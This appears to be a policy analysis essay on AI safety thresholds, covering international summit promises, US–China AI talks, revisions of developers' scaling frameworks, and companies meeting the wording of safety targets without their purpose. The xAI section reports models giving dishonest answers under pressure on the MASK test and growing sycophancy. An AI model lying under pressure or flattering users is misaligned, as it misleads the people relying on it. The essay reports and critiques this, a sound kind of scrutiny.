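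Bletchley also led to a joint scientific report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Experts nominated by about 30 governments, including China's, advise on it, and its first two full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. The report gives countries with few specialists a shared account of the evidence. By design, it makes no policy recommendations, so it could help governments decide on thresholds but could not recommend any.

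The benefit of a shared vocabulary is harder to establish. Many company frameworks cover the capabilities that the Seoul ministers named. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published thresholds for biological weapons and autonomous behaviour before the summit, so the ministers may have borrowed the categories from the companies.

Progress on the thresholds promise suffered because no government or secretariat had the task of drafting a proposal, and each new host chose its own agenda. The promise also had no firm deadline, unlike the companies' pledge to publish frameworks.

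Changes of government made matters worse. Within eight months of the agreement, the leaders who had done most to promote it had lost office or been suspended. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called an election on the day the ministers concluded the agreement, and his party lost in July. South Korea's parliament impeached the other host, President Yoon Suk Yeol, in December, and Trump replaced Biden the following month. The British and American institutes survived because they had budgets, employees and work that the new governments could redirect, while an unfinished promise in a ministerial statement was much easier to drop.

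### The American and Chinese dialogue

The United States and China, the two countries whose participation matters most, have also negotiated separately. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), American officials went to talks in Switzerland in 2024 hoping to discuss runaway AI. The Chinese delegation treated the danger as almost theoretical and raised American export controls instead. That November, the two governments still agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The incoming Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until spring 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments.

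Officials held a first AI dialogue that September as part of wider trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington the same week, the governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match closely except that the Chinese one calls the technology "AI" and the White House's calls it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The White House maintained that both leaders had agreed to use that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

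The White House did not say when the channel would start. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would disclose. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country notifies the other. He suggests an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country as a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

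This would also be a shared threshold, and probably an easier one than the Seoul ministers had promised, because it would apply after something had gone wrong and would not require anyone to delay a model. But a government would have to learn of the incident and then admit it to a rival. California has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, but those reports go to a state agency, which does not conduct diplomacy with China.

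In November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent then announced that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI and did not want AI to take "major military actions" autonomously (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

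Bessent did not define "major", so this understanding has the same gap as the Seoul statement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) observed that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the arrangement would work. Officials had set the next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is unclear whether it took place.

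Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That discussion would come close to the question the Seoul ministers left open, but it would involve two parties instead of 28 and would include China. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, is less hopeful and thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

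## How developers set and then revised their own thresholds

Governments never wrote the shared thresholds they had promised, so most thresholds for dangerous AI are set by developers for themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all published thresholds and later revised them. Some revisions replaced tests that didn't work, while others released a company from a duty before it could become burdensome.

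### From a dangerous capability to a pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic classed its existing models as ASL-2. The policy's promise about weapons is an if-then commitment.

A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. A chatbot might qualify if it could guide a beginner through the difficult steps of making a pathogen, but repeating facts from a textbook would not be enough.

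Anthropic promised to test for this capability every time it increased a model's effective compute fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. The tests were also supposed to raise an alarm while a model still had less than a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. With this sixfold buffer, the effective compute of a model that had just passed could grow fourfold before the next test without the model becoming dangerous.

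If a model reached ASL-3, Anthropic had to secure the model's weights well enough to make theft unlikely, at least by criminals and other non-state attackers. Before release, expert red-teamers also had to try, and fail, to get dangerous help from the model.

Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment whenever it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research institute that studies AI policy. The promise remained through several revisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

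The testing rules lasted only a year. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged the added risk minimal. Version 2.0 of the policy then extended the interval to six months, dropped the fixed buffer and replaced prescribed tests with a general requirement to show that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic argued that testing every three months had led its staff to test often rather than thoroughly, and that nobody knew how to calculate a reliable buffer. Both reasons are plausible, but the changes also made the policy easier to comply with.

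### Four definitions of one danger

Other developers wrote their own thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The table compares one version from each company.

| Developer and version | Whom the model would help | What it would help them do | What the company must then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain weapons and use them | Apply ASL-3 safeguards |
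| OpenAI, April 2025 ("High") | Novices with basic relevant training | Create known biological or chemical threats | Have safeguards in place before release |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | People with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | Approve a written safety argument before release |
| Meta, February 2025 | People with low or moderate skill, in one of its scenarios | Spread known weapons | Withhold a model that helps significantly; stop developing one that would "uniquely enable" an attack, if it cannot reduce the risk |

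Companies could apply these similar-looking definitions to the same model and reach different answers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework compares a model with the tools available in 2021, whereas Meta's definition uses the word "uniquely", which makes the answer depend on what else is available now.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of novices could plan an attack using the tools of 2021, 30% could do so with other companies' current models, and 33% could do so with a new model. The new model more than triples the 2021 success rate but adds only three percentage points to the rate with current models. A company that compares each new model with current ones could therefore release a series of models, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, without crossing its threshold, a problem that OpenAI's fixed baseline avoids.

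Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework takes expected harm into account, combining how likely an attack is with how many people it would hurt. A model that made a small attack much easier might therefore count for less than one that made a very large attack slightly easier. This approach is sensible, but it requires estimates that outsiders would find hard to check.

Tailoring a framework to the company has some advantages. Meta published the weights of many of its models, so it could not rely on filters that a user might remove, and its framework made withholding a model the main response. A company that serves its models from its own computers has more options. But each of these four companies could choose its baseline, class of attacker and level of unacceptable harm without the others' consent.

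### Thresholds that set off safeguards

The biological thresholds did change what companies did in 2025. Anthropic offers the best-documented case because it published its plans before it needed them.

In October 2024, Anthropic described four layers of protection it was building for models that might reach ASL-3. It would restrict who could use a model with weaker safeguards, scan questions and answers in real time, examine conversations more closely afterwards, and respond quickly when someone found a way around the filters. Its security plan included limiting access to model weights and planting decoy weight files to catch intruders.

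Seven months later, Anthropic tested its new model, Claude Opus 4. In one trial, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with access only to the internet scored 25% on average, while people who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it did not conclude that it had. The company released the model on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards, including filters aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

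OpenAI made a similar decision that July. It treated ChatGPT Agent as High for biological and chemical risk and added monitoring, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for the same kind of risk and that the company had taken precautions.

Despite their different definitions, all three companies acted within about ten weeks and before they had proof. This is some evidence that self-set thresholds can produce similar conduct without an agreement. But the companies may simply have built similarly capable models at about the same time, and they also had commercial reasons for caution, since a chatbot implicated in a biological attack would have been ruinous for its maker.

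The filters delayed some answers and sometimes blocked legitimate questions, but all three companies could still release their products. These cases are therefore good evidence that a threshold can make a company add protections, but only weak evidence that it would make a company give up a model.

Anthropic had also changed two of its rules shortly before it activated ASL-3. The original policy required it to define the next level's evaluations by the time it developed ASL-3 models. Version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, removed this requirement on the grounds that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in neat groups. Version 2.2, which took effect eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill to steal a model. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling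 Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and few employees could steal a model. That may be right, but Anthropic made the change just before it had to meet the standard.

### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI's revision of 15 April 2025 drew attention because the company wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI set four conditions: it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

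The same revision removed persuasion from the dangers that OpenAI tracks under the framework and replaced four grades of risk with two, High and Critical. OpenAI kept its rule that it would halt development of a Critical model until it had at least specified adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to cover competitors. It could now consider lowering its safeguards if any other frontier developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Sixteen months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not.

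Google DeepMind also made its promises more conditional. In May 2024, it planned to pause deployment or development, or take other steps, if a model triggered its warning tests before protections were ready. In February 2025, it described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. However, its September 2025 revision expanded its commitments by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation and extending safety reviews to some models that Google used only internally.

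Meta's original framework had no separate clause of this kind, but its phrase "uniquely enable" could have a similar effect. If a rival had already released a model that made an attack possible, an equally capable Meta model would not uniquely enable that attack. Meta issued a revised framework under a new name in April 2026, when it released its Muse Spark model.

These clauses resemble only half of conditional cooperation, because those from OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly describe how a company might relax its safeguards when others do less, rather than how it would strengthen them when others do more. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the fear of renewed racing sustains restraint, but that fear would do little to deter a developer that thinks the danger is small.

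### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026. The earlier version had required it to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It said that if a careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

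The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on the competition. An appendix describes when they apply.

| Situation | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause until safeguards are ready | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All close rivals have strong safety measures | Pause until safeguards are ready | Match or exceed their overall protection, delaying if necessary |
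| Rivals are close and at least one is careless | Pause, though Anthropic might lower the required safeguards | No promise to delay |
| One rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | No specific promise | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The third row matters most because the conditions for the first two are not easy to meet. The first row applies only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up, and the second only if it has "strong evidence" about the safety of every relevant competitor. Several companies have models close to the frontier, and none has inside knowledge of all the others. The promises in the first two rows also cover only models that pass Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

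The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* summarised the change as a decision not to stop work on a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. This is close to the practical effect but omits the duty to delay when everyone else is careful. In April, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing even where the appendix did not require it to, which it had always been free to do.

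Version 3.0 was stricter about disclosure. Anthropic promised to report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, to have outsiders review some of those reports, and to have a third party check roughly once a year whether it had followed its own procedures. It also promised to maintain or improve its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

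### Anthropic's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and later joined Anthropic, defended the rewrite, arguing that the old policy had made it harder to judge models honestly. In a passage that Gallagher quotes, he described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors continued. Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

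This is a serious argument because somebody has to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. If the evidence is evenly balanced and answering "yes" would delay the company by six months, even conscientious staff may look harder for reasons to answer "no". They might ask for another test, or point out that the participants in a trial had unusual skills. A rule with a smaller penalty for answering "yes" could therefore produce more honest answers.

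Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", as Gallagher also reports.

Version 3.0 addresses both problems by separating the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The two differ most for AI that can automate much of AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers of such AI make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could steal the model or use it to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep thorough records of its internal AI development, test its models' behaviour systematically and publish reports on the results. It aspires to meet the industry recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

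Making this division is more candid than making a promise the company doesn't expect to keep. But Anthropic also in effect admits that it might build a model without the protections it believes the world needs.

Karnofsky also rejected the idea that Anthropic had ever bound itself permanently. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published the day the policy changed, he pointed out that the company could always revise it, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if others did not make similar commitments. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

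Some of them say they got that impression from Anthropic's staff. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post recalled that almost every employee he had spoken to about the policy, though not Karnofsky, had called it an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. These are one person's memories of private conversations, but they suggest that people may have taken jobs at Anthropic, or supported it in public, because they believed the promise, a harm that the wording of an escape clause does not undo.

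Zvi Mowshowitz made this objection at length in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He credited Anthropic with building the ASL-3 safeguards, getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, and announcing the change before it broke the old rule. But he argued that the company had still broken promises that others relied on, and had made future coordination between laboratories and governments harder. In a second post, he called the new policy a plan of action instead of a set of commitments, because Anthropic could change its contents at any time.

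In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), the researcher Paul Christiano argued that even a preliminary policy reduced risk by making protective work urgent and by making a pause more likely if that work fell behind. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy keeps much of the urgency through a public list of dated goals, but makes a pause less likely. Christiano also warned that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation.

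### The July 2026 index

According to Axios, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of July 2026 found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached stated danger thresholds. The review panel called this "moving the goalposts" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly using public documents and reporting. Five companies also completed a survey. Anthropic ranked first with a C+ overall, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which each received a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the same edition, so a company could weaken its promise to pause and still move up the ranking.

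The reviewers included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, David Krueger of the University of Montreal and Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal, all of whom share the institute's concern about advanced AI. A panel with different views might have given higher grades. But the claim about promises to pause depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because readers can check it by comparing successive versions of a framework. Anthropic confirmed the claim in its own case when it explained version 3.0.

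The four changes also differ in size. Anthropic abandoned a general promise to pause, while OpenAI's April 2025 clause permits an adjustment under certain conditions, and OpenAI kept its rule on Critical models. Both companies weakened their promises, but Anthropic moved much further, partly because it had promised more to begin with.

### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is the best example of a company revising a threshold as its models approached it.

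| Version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | No threshold for AI research |
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that could significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Separate thresholds for automating entry-level research and for dramatically accelerating progress |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
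| 3.1, April 2026 | As before, but counting progress in AI capabilities and not researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | A doubled pace that also seems likely to accelerate further |

The April clarification made a large difference because a researcher who works twice as fast does not necessarily make models improve twice as fast. Experiments may still have to wait for computing power. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports METR's finding that employees with access to the company's best internal model felt about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Measured progress, however, was just short of a doubling. Scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8.

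Under version 3.4, the threshold would also not count as crossed if AI tools doubled the pace of research while other sources of progress, such as growth in computing power, slowed by half. Anthropic excluded this case because overall progress would stay constant, and the rule was meant to detect progress that feeds on itself. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

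The change took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the company's models as of 15 July and put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

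On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a filing for its stock market listing that the threshold had been met. It said the decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. A company can face legal claims for misleading investors in such a filing, while its voluntary policy carries no similar penalty.

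The declaration fits Karnofsky's argument. Nine months after Anthropic made crossing a threshold less burdensome, it declared one crossed on the basis of forecasts, before it considered any released model to have met it. Version 2.2 would have required, at a minimum, security against theft by states if progress accelerated dramatically. Under version 3.4, the declaration instead brings into force the company's own plans for research, records, testing and reports.

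Other explanations are possible. Anthropic had a legal reason to warn investors about a known risk, and perhaps a commercial reason to tell them that its research was speeding up. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, accused the company of presenting self-improving AI to potential investors as a competitive advantage, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

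### Changes since August 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework. Two weeks later, it placed Astra at its Critical threshold for cyber capability. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reported that Anthropic was considering another revision by November, this time to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

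When Anthropic delayed its next training run on 30 November, it also committed to waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The wait is meant to slow any process in which each model helps build a stronger successor. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Amodei wants the law to require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days for much more capable models. That is four to six times as long as the wait Anthropic has adopted alone. Version 3.0 made the same division between company plans and industry rules.

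Anthropic has finished the work for some of its self-set goals on time. In February, it set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 to build an internal system at least as good at finding ways around its weapons filters as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished on 6 October, after comparing the system with the outsiders' results from April to September. Anthropic judged for itself whether it had met the goal, but the goal had a date and a clear comparison, so an outside reviewer with the data could check the claim.

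### Learning or erosion

Some of the revisions reflect learning and others do not, and what a company changed is a better guide to the difference than the reason it gives. Changes to how developers measure danger look mostly like learning. For example, Anthropic had no reliable way to calculate a sixfold buffer, and its first definition of accelerated research was ambiguous, so it had good reason to change both.

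Changes to what a company must do after it finds danger look more like weakened commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all moved towards duties that depend on what their competitors do, and Anthropic gave competition as its reason. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", as Gallagher notes. Their prediction was right about the most demanding promise but too strong overall, since the companies kept their frameworks and many of their safeguards.

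The timing is harder to interpret. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before the company had to meet it, and its research threshold a week before the date on which it assessed its models. A company trying to avoid its own rules would make changes at such moments, but an honest company would too, because people often discover what is wrong with a definition only when they have to apply it.

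Companies also tightened some rules as their models approached a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it was finding it harder to rule out that its models could automate entry-level research. It promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every later model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic would not have done this if it only wanted to escape its rules. But writing a report is much less of a burden than pausing, and none of the four companies tightened a promise to stop as its models approached a threshold.

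Legislation has so far done little to prevent these revisions. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but a company can choose which document the law covers. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much less detailed compliance framework, according to Gallagher. Its more detailed policy stayed voluntary, so two months later it could drop the promise to pause without changing the framework it was legally required to follow.

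If Karnofsky is right, a heavy penalty for crossing a threshold gives a company a reason to deny crossing it, while a light penalty gives it little reason to slow down. Having an outsider decide whether a model has crossed the threshold would ease this problem. METR came close to doing this in November 2026, when it had access to Anthropic's private report and data, but Anthropic still made the decision and could redact non-public information from what METR published.

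## Meeting the wording of a target without its purpose

A company that measures its own performance can meet the wording of a target without reducing the danger the target was meant to address. There are only a few documented disputes of this kind in AI, but the English health service worked under numerical targets for years, and outsiders measured much of what followed.

### Ambulances and the eight-minute limit

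From 2001, the British government gave each health service organisation in England a yearly score of up to three stars, based on about 50 measures, of which a few key targets mattered most. It published the scores, and managers of organisations with poor scores were more likely to lose their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) examined how these organisations responded.

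One target required ambulances to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. It had existed since 1996, but in 1999–2000 some ambulance services managed only 40%. The government then made it a key target for the 2002–03 ratings, and by the end of that year even the slowest service reported nearly 70%.

Some of this improvement existed only in the records. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. When times have been altered this way, a graph of them shows a spike at eight minutes and very few calls just after it, instead of the usual uneven decline past the limit. A service that reached 700 of 1,000 patients in time would have to alter only 50 records to report 75%.

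Services could also improve their figures without altering a recorded time. They disagreed about when to start timing a response, and the share of emergency calls they graded as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Some allegedly moved their depots from the countryside to towns, which would have raised the overall percentage while rural patients waited longer.

Hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours. Some left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the limit, so those ambulances could not answer other calls. Others brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring their performance. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

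Yet many patients did get faster care. The reported share who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Surveys of patients show a smaller improvement. The share who said they had spent less than four hours there rose from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% two years later, when the official figure was 96%.

Waiting lists for planned treatment also improved. In March 2003, almost nobody in England had waited more than 12 months for a hospital admission, according to official figures. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, 10%, 16% and 22% had waited that long. The journalist Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE account of Bevan's research, had "no doubt" that the English approach worked by making managers focus on waiting times.

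Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the reported improvement was real, because nobody systematically audited the data. Much of the data came from the organisations the government was rating, and ministers who wanted good results had little reason to look for problems.

### xAI's limit on dishonest answers

A safety test for an AI model can have the same weakness if the developer chooses the test, runs it and decides what the result means. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, chose a test called MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that measures whether a model lies under pressure. The tester puts the model in a situation that rewards a false answer, then asks separately what it believes. An answer counts as dishonest if it contradicts a belief the model states consistently.

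xAI (2025) made its limit a condition of release in its framework of 20 August: a model had to give dishonest answers to fewer than half the questions. The framework contained no exception for models with particular uses. Grok 4, xAI's main model at the time, scored 43%, so the company had set a limit that its main product already met.

Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. The company released the model anyway, explaining that it did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". It also suggested that the rate might have been raised by its safety training, which taught the model to answer every request unless the user clearly intended to do something prohibited.

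The second explanation could be a fair criticism of the test, since an obedient model may lie because the scenario calls for it. But xAI could have changed its limit before releasing the model. The first explanation is also hard to reconcile with another passage in the same document, where xAI said it ran the test because customers could use the model for general chat.

Gallagher argues that loss of control may be a greater danger with coding agents, which act on computers as well as answer questions. Microsoft's *Grok Code Fast 1* reports an outside check on the model, in which the company's evaluations found it less safe than others Microsoft offered directly through Azure.

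xAI published a result that broke its own rule, rather than altering the number as the ambulance services had, but its model card did not mention the rule. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, pointed out the violation, and The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported it about a month after the release.

Later models came close to the limit or exceeded it in one mode.

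| Model | Date of xAI's report | Dishonest answers | Below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | November 2025 | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 2025 | 46% | Yes |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 2026 | 27%, on a modified test | Yes |

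xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) shows how easily a developer could change its score. When xAI added a short instruction to answer truthfully and not mislead the user, dishonest answers fell from 47% to 21% with reasoning and from 63% to 54% without reasoning. Even with the instruction, the version without reasoning would have exceeded the limit. xAI recommended the instruction to developers whose products depended on truthfulness, but did not include it in its own standard instructions for the model.

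The figures for Grok 4.1 come from The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*. The 49% is the rate of dishonest answers, although Gallagher calls it an honesty rate. This result only just met the limit. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance can move a score near 50% by about three percentage points in either direction, so 49% is weak evidence that the true rate was below half.

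Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, worsened at the same time. Grok 4 scored 0.07 on a sycophancy test, while Grok 4.1 scored 0.19 with reasoning and 0.23 without it. xAI's framework named sycophancy as a possible contributor to loss of control but set no limit on it. The Decoder suspects that xAI's effort to make the model more emotionally intelligent also made it more eager to please. If so, the increase would be a side effect rather than a deliberate attempt to game the target.

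AI Lab Watch's post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. A model could get a low score by answering MASK's questions honestly and still act against its developers when it had the means.

### OpenAI's unmet condition and Google's earlier tests

Gallagher describes two more disputes that The Midas Project followed. Both are less clear-cut than xAI's because they depend on how one reads a rule or on which model a company was running.

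In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cyber capability. According to Gallagher, OpenAI's framework should then have required safeguards against misalignment as well as misuse. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI mentioned "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it acknowledged that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

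OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for a model that could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the rule has a serious weakness. If a safeguard depends on two conditions and nobody can test for the second, the company has to decide what to assume. If it assumes the model lacks the ability, the safeguard may never apply. OpenAI had been more cautious in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT Agent as High for biological risk without definitive evidence. It could have done the same with autonomy, or clarified the rule before it had a model ready for release.

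Google's dispute concerns its 12 February 2026 upgrade to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher writes that Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

When The Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that further evaluations by Google had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

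The timing makes that plausible but does not prove it. Deep Think uses more computing power on each question, which could account for part of the higher score. But the promise Gallagher quotes depends on how much performance improves, whatever the cause, so a large enough gain would call for new evaluations even if the underlying model were old. Google may well have done them, as it said, but its initial reply shows how a company can narrow its obligations by calling an upgrade the same model.

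### Laws that rest on company frameworks

Where California, New York or the EU gives legal weight to a developer's framework, a court or regulator would mostly apply wording the company chose.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Companies began signing in mid-2025 |
| Who sets the thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer, under the code's rules |
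| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Under California's law, a developer's framework must explain how the developer assesses catastrophic risk, which thresholds it uses and how it applies safeguards. The law does not set the thresholds. The developer must not make false statements about following the framework, and if it materially changes the framework, it must publish its reasons within 30 days. New York's law is similar, but it sets shorter deadlines for reporting incidents and creates a state office to oversee developers.

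The EU code is more demanding. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but those that refuse must show another way that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also define measurable levels of risk, decide in advance which are acceptable, report to the EU's AI Office on each model and, in most cases, use outside evaluators.

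The code also covers the kind of question that arose over Deep Think. METR (2025) published a template framework, based mainly on the code, with a heading for "similarly safe or safer models". The idea is that a company can do less testing if a model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. To rely on old evaluations, a company would therefore have to make that comparison explicitly.

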